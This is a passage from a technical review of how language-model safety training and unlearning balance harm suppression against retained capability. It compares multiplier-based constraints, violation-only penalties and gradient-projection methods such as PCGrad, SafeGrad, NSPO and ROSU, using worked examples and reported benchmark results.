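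To test whether the weight needed to be adjustable, they also trained with the reward minus ν times the cost, holding ν at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. GPT-4 compared the resulting models' responses with those of the original Alpaca. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but neither improved the model as much as the adjustable weight did.

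This is direct evidence for an adjustable weight in refusal training, though the seven fixed weights form a coarse grid, and a value such as 1.5 or 3 might have done better. A stricter comparison would have used a fixed weight equal to the multiplier's average in the successful run, to separate the benefit of adjusting the weight during training from that of choosing a good value.

Over the three rounds, the share of responses that human annotators considered harmful fell from 53.1% to 2.5%. That drop can't be credited to the multiplier alone, because before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the latest model and added the successful attacks to its training prompts.

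### Limiting lost ability or limiting forgetting

With a constraint, training pushes one objective as far as possible and only holds the other to a set level, so the developer has to decide which objective to constrain. Two unlearning methods constrain opposite objectives.

Entesari, Hatami and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Entropic Unlearning*, limit the loss of retained ability, as Cheng and colleagues do. Their method, primal-dual unlearning, sets the limit relative to the original model:

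minimise L_forget subject to L_retain ≤ (1 + δ) × the original model's L_retain

A δ of 0.1 would let the retain loss rise by a tenth. The original model already does well on the retained data, so Entesari and colleagues see no reason to lower that loss further. They argue that minimizing a weighted sum still pushes the loss down, which makes forgetting harder and can overfit the model to the retained examples. In their method, the multiplier falls while the retain loss is below its limit. If the multiplier reaches zero, only the forgetting objective remains active.

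Their forget loss flattens the model's predictions. A model gives every possible token a raw score before choosing one, and the loss is the squared gap between the highest score and the average. It reaches zero only when all the scores are equal and the model is guessing at random, which is far more extreme than not knowing a subject. Training starts with some epochs at a constant weight, then alternates one update to the model with one update to the multiplier.

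Entesari and colleagues tested the method on TOFU, in which a model learns about invented authors and then has to forget some of them. On Llama-3.2-3B, the score for general usefulness rose from 0.66 to 0.68. The forgetting score reached 0.91, compared with 0.69 for a model trained without those authors, so the method removed more than unlearning requires. A judge model rated the fluency of the answers at 7.8 out of 10, down from 9.8 for the original model, a drop that Entesari and colleagues attribute to incoherent replies about the forgotten authors.

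The constraint was less successful on MUSE-News. With Llama-2-7B, the score for retained knowledge fell from 0.56 to 0.40, the lowest of the five methods tested, even though the constraint was supposed to protect that knowledge. The constraint limited the loss on retained training data, while the score measured answers to questions. The comparisons are also weak evidence about constraints versus well-tuned weights, because every rival method used a weight of 1 and its own forget loss.

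Choi and colleagues put the limit on forgetting instead. SAUL, their method from August 2026, sets a target τ for the loss on the forget set:

minimise L_retain subject to L_forget ≥ τ

λ ← [λ + η_λ(τ − L_forget)]₊

Here L_forget is the ordinary training loss, which rises as the model forgets. Choi and colleagues derive the update from the augmented Lagrangian method, which adds a penalty on the squared violation. But SAUL takes only one model step for each multiplier step, so its update has the same form as the basic one.

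When λ reaches zero, SAUL skips the forgetting update and trains only on retained data. On TOFU, the target forget loss was 10 and the step size for λ was 0.001. A forget loss of 15 would lower λ by 0.005 per step, taking it from 0.02 to zero in four steps. If training on retained data later revived the forgotten material and the forget loss fell below 10, λ would rise and forgetting would resume.

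SAUL also computes the retain gradient at a nearby point where retained performance is worse, and the forget gradient at a nearby point where the forgotten material is easier to recover. This should make both retention and forgetting more stable under small changes to the parameters. SAUL keeps a separate optimiser state for each objective and applies the forgetting step and the retain step one after the other, so it combines a constraint with an alternating schedule that switches objectives after every step.

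### What SAUL achieved

Choi and colleagues also added the controller (the target and its multiplier) to three other unlearning methods. The table gives results on TOFU with Llama-3.2-1B when 1% of the data had to be forgotten. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts, as judged by GPT-5.1. The original model scored 81.9. All the methods in the table left the model with almost no correct answers about the forgotten authors.

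| Method | Without controller | With controller |
|---|---|---|
| Separate optimiser states | 61.9 | 64.8 |
| Sharp Min–Max | 62.6 | 67.1 |
| Relearning-resilient | 55.2 | 57.6 |
| SAUL | 57.3 | 72.8 |

The controller improved the three existing methods by 2.4 to 4.5 points and SAUL by 15.5. Part of SAUL's larger gain depends on the nearby point it uses for the forget gradient. When Choi and colleagues used the ordinary forget loss instead, the controller raised the score by only about 5 points, from 61.2 to 66.0. Versions with the controller also had a target and a multiplier step size to tune, which gave the researchers more chances to find a good result.

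Most of SAUL's gain came from questions about real authors, where accuracy rose from 41% to 71%. These authors resemble the forgotten ones but are not among them, much as borderline requests resemble harmful ones. Continuing to train on the forgetting objective after it had succeeded seems to have damaged this related knowledge most.

BLUR, which ranks forgetting above retention, scored 71.4 but still answered 36% of the questions about forgotten authors correctly. Primal-dual unlearning scored 66.2 and answered 8% correctly. When Choi and colleagues reworded the questions, primal-dual unlearning's rate rose to 37%, not far below the original model's 50%. SAUL's rate on the reworded questions was 1.5%, but its lead in general usefulness was less clear there because results varied much more between runs.

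On other benchmarks, SAUL did about as well as BLUR. After both had removed hazardous knowledge to near-chance levels on WMDP, SAUL scored 54.2% on MMLU and BLUR 54.0%. On MUSE-Books, SAUL scored 48.3 on retained knowledge and BLUR 48.4, although SAUL forgot more of the material it was meant to unlearn.

Choi and colleagues want a model to forget enough but no more than necessary. On MUSE-Books, their model forgot more than necessary. A model trained without the books scored 28.9 on questions about them, because some answers are guessable or appear elsewhere. They tuned SAUL towards a score of about 5, and it ended at 0.8. The controller can stop only at the target loss it is given, here 55, and that loss doesn't translate directly into a score on questions.

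The targets also varied widely: 10 on TOFU, 40 on MUSE-News, 55 on MUSE-Books and 0.0015 on WMDP, which uses a different loss. Choi and colleagues had to search for them, much as a developer would search for a weight. This weakens Ramirez and colleagues' claim that levels transfer between tasks more naturally than weights do. The claim is plausible for a measured rate of harmful compliance, but not for a loss whose scale depends on the data and the formula.

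These experiments all concern unlearning. A version of SAUL for refusal training would stop training on harmful requests once the model refused them reliably enough, and resume if it began to comply again. This might reduce over-refusal, because Chen and colleagues found that harmful and borderline requests produce similar gradients.

### Oscillation, noise and averages

A multiplier responds to violations only after they occur, so it can overshoot. In the one-parameter example, raising its step size from 1 to 10 makes training diverge. The first update sets λ to 18.75, which moves θ from 1 to −2.75, and the swings then grow.

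Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) met a similar problem in *Safe RLHF-V*, which extends Safe RLHF to models that handle images as well as text. Plain multiplier updates could make the model collapse, so the team capped λ. In the one-parameter example, a cap of 5 lets the run with a step size of 10 settle at −0.5. A cap of 2 would hold θ at −0.33, where the suppression loss is still above its limit. The method would then be a fixed weighted sum with too low a weight.

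With the cap in place, the multiplier in Ji and colleagues' training run rose quickly to its maximum and stayed there while unsafe responses became less common. The multiplier then oscillated while the cost stayed close to its limit, and finally fell to zero. They also trained Qwen2-VL-7B with several starting values for the weight, either keeping it fixed or letting it adjust. With fixed weights, helpfulness and safety depended heavily on the value, and extreme values produced gibberish. With adjustable weights, the model won about 70% of comparisons on both measures whatever the starting value. Adjusting the weight thus removed the need to choose a good initial value, but Ji and colleagues still had to set the limit, the cap and the multiplier's step size.

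Ramirez and colleagues recommend damping the oscillation with a proportional-integral controller, a standard engineering tool. The basic multiplier sums past violations. The controller adds a term proportional to the current violation, and this term disappears as soon as the model meets the limit. It also adds a damping setting, and they think that having to tune such settings for each new problem is a serious obstacle to wider use.

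The updates to λ are also noisy because each relies on a small batch of examples. Suppose the limit is 1% harmful compliance and each batch contains 32 harmful requests. One harmful answer makes the batch's rate 3.1%, so the measured rate is either zero or more than three times the limit. Even for a model exactly at the limit, about 72% of batches would contain no harmful answer and lower λ, while the rest would raise it sharply. A moving average, such as the one Dai and colleagues use, smooths these jumps but delays the response to a real change.

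Safe RLHF also limits only the average cost of responses. Nine responses with a cost of −5 and one with a cost of 10 average −3.5, which satisfies a limit of −3 even though one response is seriously harmful. The harmful responses could all concern the same topic.

In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) point out that the theoretical guarantees for multiplier methods apply to an average over the models produced during training. A developer releases only one of these models, and Pandit and colleagues consider it impossible to average the parameters of models this large.

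### Penalising only violations

Pandit and colleagues return to a fixed weight but apply it only when the model exceeds the limit:

maximise E[reward] − λ·max(E[cost] − limit, 0)

This looks like a fixed weighted sum but behaves differently once the model has met the limit. The penalty on violations is then zero, so training can focus on capability. A weighted sum would continue to favour any further reduction in harm, however much capability is lost. The table shows where each method would settle in the one-parameter example if the limit on L_sup is again 0.125.

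| Weight on suppression | Fixed weighted sum | Penalty on violations only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | θ = 0 | θ = 0 |
| 3 | θ = −0.50 | θ = −0.50 |
| 10 | θ = −0.82 | θ = −0.50 |
| 30 | θ = −0.94 | θ = −0.50 |

The weighted sum meets the limit exactly only with a weight of 3, while the penalty does so with any weight of 3 or more. With the penalty, the developer therefore only needs a weight that is large enough. Ramirez and colleagues explicitly exempt such penalties from their criticism and count them as constrained methods.

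Pandit and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose the reward never exceeds R_max and the weight is at least R_max/ε, where ε is now the violation the developer will tolerate. The best model under the penalty then exceeds the limit by at most ε, and its reward is at least as high as that of the best model that meets the limit exactly. This is because a model that exceeded the limit by more than ε would incur a penalty larger than R_max, making its total score negative. A model within the limit incurs no penalty, so it would score higher.

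The last step assumes that the best permitted model has a reward of at least zero. If rewards can be as low as −R_max, the weight has to be twice as large. The required weight also grows quickly as the tolerance shrinks. With a maximum reward of 10 and a tolerance of 0.1, it is 100. The theorem describes the best possible model, which training may not find. The limit still applies to the average cost. Pandit and colleagues chose not to limit each response separately because training would then depend on the single worst violation.

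A large weight can also cause oscillation, because the penalty's gradient switches on and off abruptly. With a weight of 10 and a learning rate of 0.1 in the one-parameter example, θ jumps to about −0.85 whenever it rises above −0.5, then climbs back over the next two steps. A smaller learning rate shrinks these jumps.

Pandit and colleagues also replaced the cost model with one that learns only from labels of safe and unsafe. The original learns partly from pairwise comparisons, and they argue that it can score a harmless response as harmful because annotators compared that response with even safer ones. For example, it gave a high harm score to a reply telling a novelist that a character without a lockpick should call a locksmith. Any limit on such a score would push the model away from harmless answers that mention danger.

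They tested both cost models on 1,000 responses from Dai and colleagues' data. The original flagged 422 of the 466 safe responses as unsafe, and the replacement flagged 22. The original's overall accuracy was 58%, although Dai and colleagues had reported about 85% or more for their cost models. The two groups probably ran their tests differently, so the contrast may be exaggerated.

To separate the effects of the two changes, Pandit and colleagues trained a model with each combination of cost model and training objective. Human evaluators judged the responses. The first figure is the share judged safe, and the second is the share judged both safe and helpful.

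| Cost model | Adjustable multiplier, % | Fixed penalty on violations, % |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.0 / 59.2 | 70.3 / 63.0 |
| Replacement | 75.3 / 65.6 | 93.6 / 90.3 |

With the original cost model, changing the objective raised the share of safe responses by 6 points. Replacing the cost model while keeping the multiplier raised it by 11 points, and changing both raised it by 30. Measuring harm accurately during training therefore seems to matter at least as much as the method used to enforce the limit. However, the prompts came from the same collection as the replacement cost model's training data, which probably favours that model.

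The weight still needed tuning. With a weight of 30, all the responses fell within the safe region, but safe but borderline answers became much less helpful. The penalty depends on the average cost, so when the average exceeds the limit, training lowers the cost of every kind of response, including safe answers with moderately high scores, which a penalty on violations should in theory leave alone. A weight that varied between 3 and 10 avoided this but left many responses to jailbreak prompts unsafe.

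Pandit and colleagues settled on a fixed weight after trying several. Human reviewers then examined responses to XSTest's 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. The new model answered 225 of the safe prompts and refused 191 of the unsafe ones, compared with 221 and 179 for Safe RLHF. It refused more harmful requests without refusing more borderline ones, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the penalty from that of the better cost model.

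## The case for correcting conflicting gradients

An adjustable multiplier raises the weight on safety only after the model has exceeded its limit. Gradient correction is meant to prevent the damage within each training step by removing the part of one gradient that would undo progress on the other objective.

Advocates of correction argue that most of a conflicting gradient is usually harmless. In the worst case Yi and colleagues measured, the gradients were about 99 degrees apart. At that angle, removing the opposing part of a gradient leaves about 99% of its length. A developer who instead outweighs the whole gradient may therefore lose useful learning to counter a small part of it.

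### One conflict and four possible steps

Suppose the capability gradient is g_cap = (3, −1) and the gradient of the suppression objective is g_safe = (−1, 2). Their inner product is −5 and the angle between them is 135 degrees, a much stronger conflict than in the earlier two-parameter example. Their sum is (2, 1), which is at a right angle to g_safe. A gradient descent step along this sum with a small learning rate η therefore lowers the capability loss by about 5η but leaves the suppression loss unchanged to first order.

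One-sided projection edits only one gradient. To protect safety, the developer removes from g_cap its component along g_safe:

g_cap′ = g_cap − (g_cap·g_safe / ‖g_safe‖²) g_safe = (3, −1) + (−1, 2) = (2, 1)

(The result equals the plain sum only by coincidence.) Adding g_safe gives an update of (1, 3), which lowers the suppression loss by 5η and leaves the capability loss unchanged to first order.

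Two-sided projection also edits g_safe in the same way, which gives (0.5, 1.5), and then adds the two edited gradients. The fourth option in the table edits only g_safe to protect capability.

| Update | Direction | Fall in capability loss | Fall in suppression loss | Equivalent weights (capability, safety) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (2, 1) | 5η | 0 | 1, 1 |
| One-sided, protecting safety | (1, 3) | 0 | 5η | 1, 2 |
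| One-sided, protecting capability | (3.5, 0.5) | 10η | −2.5η | 1.5, 1 |
| Two-sided | (2.5, 2.5) | 5η | 2.5η | 1.5, 2 |

In this case, only two-sided projection improves both objectives. One-sided projection protects only one of them. If the developer protects capability, for example, the suppression loss rises because the unedited capability gradient still opposes safety.

### PCGrad

*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduced two-sided projection under the name PCGrad. The algorithm compares each task's gradient with those of the other tasks in random order. Whenever the inner product is negative, it subtracts the component along the other task's gradient. It then passes the sum of the edited gradients to the optimiser. If no gradients conflict, this is the sum of the original gradients. The order matters only with three or more tasks, where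 removing one conflict can bring back another.

Yu and colleagues think conflict between gradients is harmful only when combined with a large difference in their lengths and high curvature, which means that the slope changes quickly along the step. The longer gradient then dominates the sum, and because of the curvature, its task improves less and the other task suffers more than you would expect from the gradients.

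They proved that a PCGrad step lowers the total loss at least as much as a plain step when all three conditions hold and the learning rate is large enough. For two tasks, the theorem requires

cos φ ≤ −2‖g₁‖‖g₂‖ / (‖g₁‖² + ‖g₂‖²)

where φ is the angle between the gradients. With a cosine of −0.16, the lowest that Yi and colleagues measured, one gradient would have to be at least 12 times as long as the other. PCGrad may help under weaker conditions too, but the theorem doesn't show it.

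Yu and colleagues reported that PCGrad gave an absolute improvement of more than 30% in multi-task reinforcement learning, but plain or tuned sums matched it in the later multi-task studies. Some of PCGrad's apparent speed can come from taking longer steps. In the example, it lowers the total loss by 7.5η, compared with 5η for the plain sum, but its step is 58% longer. Raising the plain sum's learning rate by 58% would lower the total loss by 7.9η but would still make no progress on safety.

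### Projection as a change of weight

The last column of the table follows from rearranging the formula for one-sided projection:

g_cap′ + g_safe = g_cap + [1 − (g_cap·g_safe)/‖g_safe‖²] g_safe

The right-hand side is a weighted sum. Its weight on safety has grown by −(g_cap·g_safe)/‖g_safe‖², which is positive when the gradients conflict. In the example, the weight rises from 1 to 2. Two-sided projection raises both weights. With only two gradients, a weighted sum can therefore produce any step that projection can, and projection only adds a way to choose new weights at every step.

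That can help when the safety gradient shrinks. A model that already refuses most harmful requests has a small suppression loss and usually a short gradient, but training on other data can still raise that loss. Suppose g_safe shrinks to (−0.1, 0.2) while g_cap stays the same. With a fixed safety weight of 2, the suppression loss rises by 0.4η per step. One-sided projection raises the weight to 11, so the loss still falls slightly. A fixed weight large enough here might be far too large earlier in training.

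However, correcting the gradients takes away some of the developer's control over the trade-off. In the one-parameter example, where the capability optimum is at 1 and the suppression optimum is at −1, the gradients point in opposite directions everywhere in between. Two-sided projection then removes both completely, so a model that starts at 0.5 stays there. One-sided projection that protects safety removes only the capability gradient, so the model moves all the way to −1.

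This agrees with Yu and colleagues' convergence theorem for two convex losses, under which PCGrad reaches either the minimum of the plain sum or a point where the gradients are exactly opposed, which could be anywhere on the trade-off curve. They argue that batch noise makes exact opposition unlikely in practice. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) objects more generally that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step, which makes its behaviour hard to analyse.

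Projection also lacks the stopping point that a constraint level provides, because its weight depends on the lengths and directions of the gradients rather than on how often the model complies with harmful requests.

### Protecting safety from a customer's data

SafeGrad, a method from Yi and colleagues, uses one-sided projection during fine-tuning on a customer's data. At each step, it computes one gradient on that data and another on a small set of safety examples. If the two conflict, it removes the part of the customer's gradient that opposes the safety gradient, then adds the safety gradient with a weight of 1.

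SafeGrad also changes the suppression objective. Ordinary refusal training specifies one wanted response. SafeGrad instead penalises KL divergence from the original model on the safety examples, which gives the model a target probability for every possible next word.

The researchers fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on SST-2, the sentence-labelling task, with harmful examples making up 5% to 25% of the data. On average, the models gave unsafe answers to 4.2% of harmful prompts after SafeGrad and 49.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. Task accuracy was 94.4% with SafeGrad and 94.8% with ordinary fine-tuning. SafeGrad did better than mixing in safety examples only when there was more harmful data. With 5% harmful data, Gemma's harm score was 3.3% with SafeGrad and 3.1% with added safety examples. With 25%, the scores were 4.2% and 37.5%.

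The next table shows results for Gemma with 20% harmful data and separates the effects of some of the components. The last column is memory use multiplied by training time.

| Method | Harm score, % | Accuracy, % | Gigabyte-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 54.1 | 94.4 | 7.3 |
| Safety examples mixed in | 32.7 | 93.8 | not reported |
| Lisa | 43.3 | 93.9 | 18.3 |
| Projection with refusal loss | 11.7 | 93.7 | 14.4 |
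| Projection with KL loss | 4.4 | 93.5 | 27.7 |

Projection with an ordinary refusal loss did much better than mixing, but the two methods also gave safety very different weights. Mixing added 100 safety examples to 1,000 customer examples, so safety had about a tenth of the weight of the customer's task. SafeGrad gave the two gradients equal weight before any projection. A fair test would compare projection with a plain sum of the two gradients at equal weights.

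The measured angles suggest that such a sum might work well. With 25% harmful data, the average cosine was −0.05. If the gradients were equally long, projection would raise the safety weight only from 1 to 1.05. To double the weight, the customer's gradient would have to be 20 times as long as the safety gradient. This could happen once the safety loss is small, but Yi and colleagues report only the cosines, not the gradient lengths.

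The KL loss may matter more than projection. When both losses were used with projection, ten safety examples and 10% harmful data, the harm score was 4.6% with the KL loss and 31.5% with the refusal loss. Increasing the safety weight from 0.5 to 100 lowered the harm score only from 4.4% to 3.4%, and accuracy from 93.9% to 92.8%. The main experiments don't include the KL loss without projection, so it's unclear how much projection adds to it.

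### Choosing the protected side at random

Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronGuard*, also protect a model during fine-tuning, but when the gradients conflict, they choose at random which one to edit rather than always favouring safety. Their suppression objective trains the model to refuse both normally and when some of the internal units most associated with refusal are switched off. This is meant to help the model resist manipulative prompts and tampering after release.

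In the two-gradient example, half of the conflicting steps would be (1, 3) and the other half (3.5, 0.5). On average, the capability loss would fall by 5η and the suppression loss by 1.25η. But each (3.5, 0.5) step raises the suppression loss by 2.5η, although Gao and colleagues state that their update always moves the objectives in non-opposing directions. Random choice can balance the objectives only over many steps.

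The experiments covered Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Falcon3-7B on four tasks. The table compares ways of combining the same two losses for Llama on SST-2. Each result is an average over ten runs, and the third column also averages over five kinds of prompt attack.

| Combination | Task accuracy, % | Successful prompt attacks, % | Successful tampering, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 59 | 12 | 80 |
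| Two-sided projection | 66 | 12 | 22 |
| One-sided, chosen at random | 92 | 1 | 4 |

These are the largest differences between projection and a plain sum in any of the refusal experiments, but they are hard to explain. Guessing would give about 50% accuracy on SST-2, so the plain sum seems to have failed at the task rather than struck a different balance between safety and capability. It was also worse on safety. Each projected step is still a weighted sum of the same two gradients, and the ratio of weights in two-sided projection falls between the ratios in the two one-sided steps.

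Gao and colleagues say they edit only one gradient to avoid shrinking the update. In the example, however, editing both gradients gives a step no shorter than editing either one alone, and when gradients of similar length conflict mildly, the step is longer than both one-sided steps. They varied the safety weight between 0.5 and 2 only with projection on, where no kind of attack succeeded more than 8% of the time. They report a single weight without projection. Searching over weights and learning rates for the plain sum would show whether it fails because of gradient conflict or poor settings.

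### Projecting out many directions

Some methods protect several directions at once, and no weighted sum of the two original objectives can reproduce their steps. Suppose a model has three parameters and two abilities to protect, with gradients (1, 0, 0) for mathematics and (0, 1, 0) for coding. The safety gradient is (−2, 1, 1).

If the developer adds the two capability gradients together and removes the safety gradient's component along their sum, (1, 1, 0), the result is (−1.5, 1.5, 1). A step in this direction leaves the total capability loss unchanged, but only because coding improves by as much as mathematics gets worse. If the developer instead removes the safety gradient's component along each capability gradient separately, the result is (0, 0, 1), and both abilities stay the same. No combination of (1, 1, 0) and (−2, 1, 1) gives that step. However, it reduces the suppression loss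 by only 1η, compared with 5.5η for the first step.

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to safety training. Its method, OGPSA, computes one gradient on helpfulness examples and another on truthfulness examples. It removes both directions from each safety gradient and recalculates the directions every few steps. The capability gradients only define these protected directions and don't update the model. OGPSA removes the directions even when there is no conflict, so if a safety step happened to improve helpfulness, it would lose that improvement too.

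Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 safety examples, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with DPO. They compared OGPSA with ordinary training and with a blend that added 10,000 general examples. The table shows accuracy on SimpleQA (short factual questions), the score on IFEval (following precise instructions), and the safety score on StrongReject (harmful requests).

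| Model and method | SimpleQA | IFEval | StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 3.3 | 64.3 | 44.8 |
| Qwen, safety data only | 0.5 | 51.9 | 95.5 |
| Qwen, general data mixed in | 3.5 | 56.9 | 73.2 |
| Qwen, OGPSA | 3.0 | 64.0 | 97.1 |
| Llama, original | 1.9 | 67.3 | 56.6 |
| Llama, safety data only | 0.3 | 43.3 | 99.9 |
| Llama, general data mixed in | 4.1 | 59.2 | 75.7 |
| Llama, OGPSA | 3.3 | 57.7 | 94.5 |

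On Qwen, OGPSA kept nearly all of the abilities that would otherwise have been lost, without reducing safety on this test. On Llama, it still lost nearly ten points on IFEval. It was much safer than mixing on both models. But mixing was tested at only one ratio of safety data to general data, and its high SimpleQA scores and low safety scores suggest that a larger share of safety data might have given a better balance.

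Another experiment tests more directly whether separate directions matter. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen with DPO and removed either both directions or a single gradient computed on the mixed data. The single gradient is equivalent to a weighted sum of two gradients with changing weights. IFEval was 63.4 with two directions and 61.0 with one, but the two versions scored within 0.3 points of each other on SimpleQA, MMLU and StrongReject. Most of OGPSA's benefit on these tests therefore needed only one protected direction.

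The protected directions soon go out of date. When Sun and colleagues recalculated them every five steps, SimpleQA accuracy was 3.35%, close to the original model's 3.33%. When they calculated them only once, it was 1.50%, no better than ordinary DPO.

### Leaving a layer's output unchanged

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, define the protected directions from the model's internal inputs instead of its gradients. Much of a language model consists of layers that multiply their input by a matrix of weights W. Their method, NSPO, first runs 1,000 examples of mathematics, coding and common-sense questions through the original model and collects each layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix K. If safety training changes W by Δ, and ΔK = 0, then

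(W + Δ)K = WK

The layer's output on the protected examples stays the same. If this holds in every layer, the next layer also receives the same input, so the whole model behaves as before on those examples.

To find suitable changes, NSPO calculates the eigenvectors of KKᵀ, which are directions in the space of inputs. Each has an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the general examples use it. NSPO projects every safety gradient onto the directions with eigenvalues below 0.0005. The examples contain far more tokens than a layer has dimensions, so few directions, if any, are completely unused, and the threshold gives only approximate protection.

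The training uses reinforcement learning on 11,000 safety prompts, with a safety classifier providing the reward. The table compares NSPO with other methods on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench show the percentage of harmful responses, MATH shows accuracy on competition problems, and AlpacaEval shows the win rate in instruction following. BFPO trains on a single loss that combines preferences for helpfulness and safety. The weighted-sum row is the version of Zhao and colleagues' method that gives extra weight to the words that begin a refusal.

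| Model | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | MATH | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.8 | 41.9 | 74.8 | 94.4 |
| Safe RLHF | 32.3 | 38.0 | 44.6 | 57.0 |
| Weighted sum | 0.5 | 15.0 | 37.2 | 76.0 |
| BFPO | 11.3 | 34.3 | 74.6 | 95.2 |
| NSPO | 0.5 | 19.5 | 75.1 | 94.3 |

NSPO was about as safe as the weighted sum but lost much less ability. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it reduced harmful responses on HarmBench from 7.5% to 0.2%, while MMLU stayed almost the same and AlpacaEval fell from 96.2% to 93.2%.

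There is reason to be cautious about the baselines. Niu and colleagues used the settings from each method's published code instead of tuning them for these models, and Qwen was more harmful on HarmBench after Safe RLHF training than before. Their formula for the weighted sum also omits the retain term, which Zhao and colleagues gave most of the weight in their own experiments.

A closer comparison uses the same reinforcement learning with a KL penalty instead of NSPO's projection. With neither, the model became safe but lost general ability. The penalty preserved general ability but lost much of the safety gain, while NSPO largely kept both. Niu and colleagues seem to have tried only one weight for the penalty, which they give as 0.1 in one place and 0.001 in another.

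With NSPO, the developer still chooses a trade-off between safety and general ability, but sets it with a threshold instead of a weight. Lowering the threshold or collecting inputs from more examples leaves fewer directions available for safety training, which preserves more general ability but makes the model less safe.

Protection covers only behaviour that the chosen examples represent. Mathematics and coding questions contain little information about which borderline requests the model should answer. A developer could add borderline requests to the protected set, but their gradients resemble those of harmful requests, so protecting them could remove much of the gradient that safety training needs.

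### Forgetting without disturbing retained data

*Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* (Cai, Choi et al., 2026) presents ROSU, a method for protecting capability during unlearning that builds on UAM. At each step, UAM temporarily moves the model to a nearby point where it does worse on the forget set, then computes the retain gradient there. This prepares the model to perform well on retained data after it has forgotten the rest.

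The temporary move can damage performance on retained data. ROSU therefore uses the part of the forget gradient that is perpendicular to the retain gradient. It moves a distance ρ in this direction to find the temporary point, then uses the same direction, scaled up, for the forgetting step. To first order, this step leaves the retain loss unchanged.

Restricting the update's direction slows forgetting. For a step of fixed length, the first-order gain is multiplied by sin θ, where θ is the angle between the forget and retain gradients. Forgetting is about 1% slower when the cosine is 0.16 and 56% slower when it is 0.9. Projection therefore slows forgetting most where forbidden and permitted material are most alike.

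Cai and colleagues tested ROSU mainly on image classifiers. Each total in the table is the sum of three differences in accuracy from a model retrained without the forgotten data, measured on retained images, forgotten images and new test images. Smaller totals are better.

| Data to forget | PCGrad | UAM | ROSU |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one class | 3.70 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| CIFAR-10, random images | 4.08 | 2.43 | 0.26 |
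| CIFAR-100, one class | 5.47 | 1.36 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-100, random images | 11.80 | 2.54 | 0.67 |

ROSU's advantage over UAM was largest for random images, where the forget and retain gradients were most similar. PCGrad also uses projection but ended up much further from the retrained model, so projecting the final update isn't enough to explain ROSU's success.

The evidence is more mixed in language models. On TOFU, with Llama-3.2-1B, ROSU had an overall score of 0.58, compared with 0.50 for UAM, 0.06 for PCGrad and 0.61 for a model trained without the forgotten authors. PCGrad removed far more than training without those authors would have, which lowered its privacy score to 0.02. On WMDP, ROSU and UAM were nearly equal. ROSU scored 57.0% on MMLU and 28.9% on hazardous biology questions, where guessing gives 25%, while UAM scored 56.4% and 29.3%.

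### Noisy gradients

These calculations assume that the developer knows the true gradients, but in practice developers estimate each gradient from a small batch of examples, so it is very noisy. *Careful with that Scalpel* (Hsieh, Thornton and colleagues, 2024) shows why this can make projection almost useless. When noise dominates the gradient used for projection, its direction is nearly random. In a model with p parameters, projection then removes on average only 1/p of the other gradient, so the result is practically a plain weighted sum.

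Noise weakens the correction even when it is less extreme. Suppose each batch adds noise three times as long as g_safe in the two-gradient example, spread evenly over a very large number of parameters. The inner product still averages about −5, but the squared length of the measured safety gradient grows from 5 to 50. Projection then raises the safety weight by about 0.1 instead of 1.

Hsieh and colleagues' remedy, Bloop, projects against a moving average of past gradients, which is less noisy. They trained a 12-layer language model on a large web dataset and a small high-quality one, and a translation model on a similar pair. In both cases, Bloop gave a better trade-off than mixed training. PCGrad behaved much like mixed training in all their experiments. But Bloop only equalled the other methods when one image model was trained on two datasets.

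The average has to be recent as well as smooth. Bloop worked best when each new batch contributed 1% or 10% to it. At 90%, the average was so noisy that training followed almost the same path as with a plain sum, and at 0.1% it was out of date.

None of these tasks involved refusal or unlearning, but the problem probably affects both. SafeGrad uses batches of ten examples, which makes it more likely that its success comes from its loss and weights. Developers can reduce the noise with larger batches. Sun and colleagues used up to 200 examples for each protected direction, and Cai and colleagues found that larger retain batches brought ROSU's steps closer to a true right angle.

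### Step size and cost

Most of the guarantees hold only for small steps. A gradient describes the slope at one point, so a step that is neutral there can still raise the retain loss through curvature. Cai and colleagues prove that moving a distance ρ at a right angle to the retain gradient changes the retain loss by at most Mρ²/2, where M is a bound on the curvature. Doubling the distance quadruples this limit. When they used ROSU's neutral forgetting step without the retain gradient, performance on retained data got worse in every setting.

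NSPO's protection is less sensitive to step size, because a change of any size leaves a layer's output the same if ΔK = 0. But its proof that safety improves requires a sufficiently small learning rate, and even then safety may not improve if the whole safety gradient lies in protected directions.

The optimiser can also undo the effect of projection. Adam divides each entry of the update by a running measure of that entry's size. On its first step, this turns (2, 1), (1, 3) and (2.5, 2.5) all into (1, 1), so the plain sum and both projections move the model identically. Later steps differ, but Adam isn't guaranteed to preserve the right angles that the projection created.

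Finally, the corrections need extra memory and computing time. For a model with 8 billion parameters, one additional gradient takes 16 gigabytes at two bytes per entry, so OGPSA's two stored directions would take 32 gigabytes. Training only a small set of added parameters, as SafeGrad and NeuronGuard do, avoids most of this extra memory use. On CIFAR-10, ROSU took about 3.0 minutes, compared with 1.6 for simple fine-tuning and 34 for retraining from scratch.

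NSPO adds relatively little computation because it finds the protected directions once, before training. On Llama, a step took 85 seconds, compared with 81 without projection and 108 with a KL penalty, which requires running a second model. SafeGrad, which also needs a second model for its KL loss, used nearly four times the gigabyte-hours of ordinary fine-tuning. The same resources would be enough for a small search over fixed weights.

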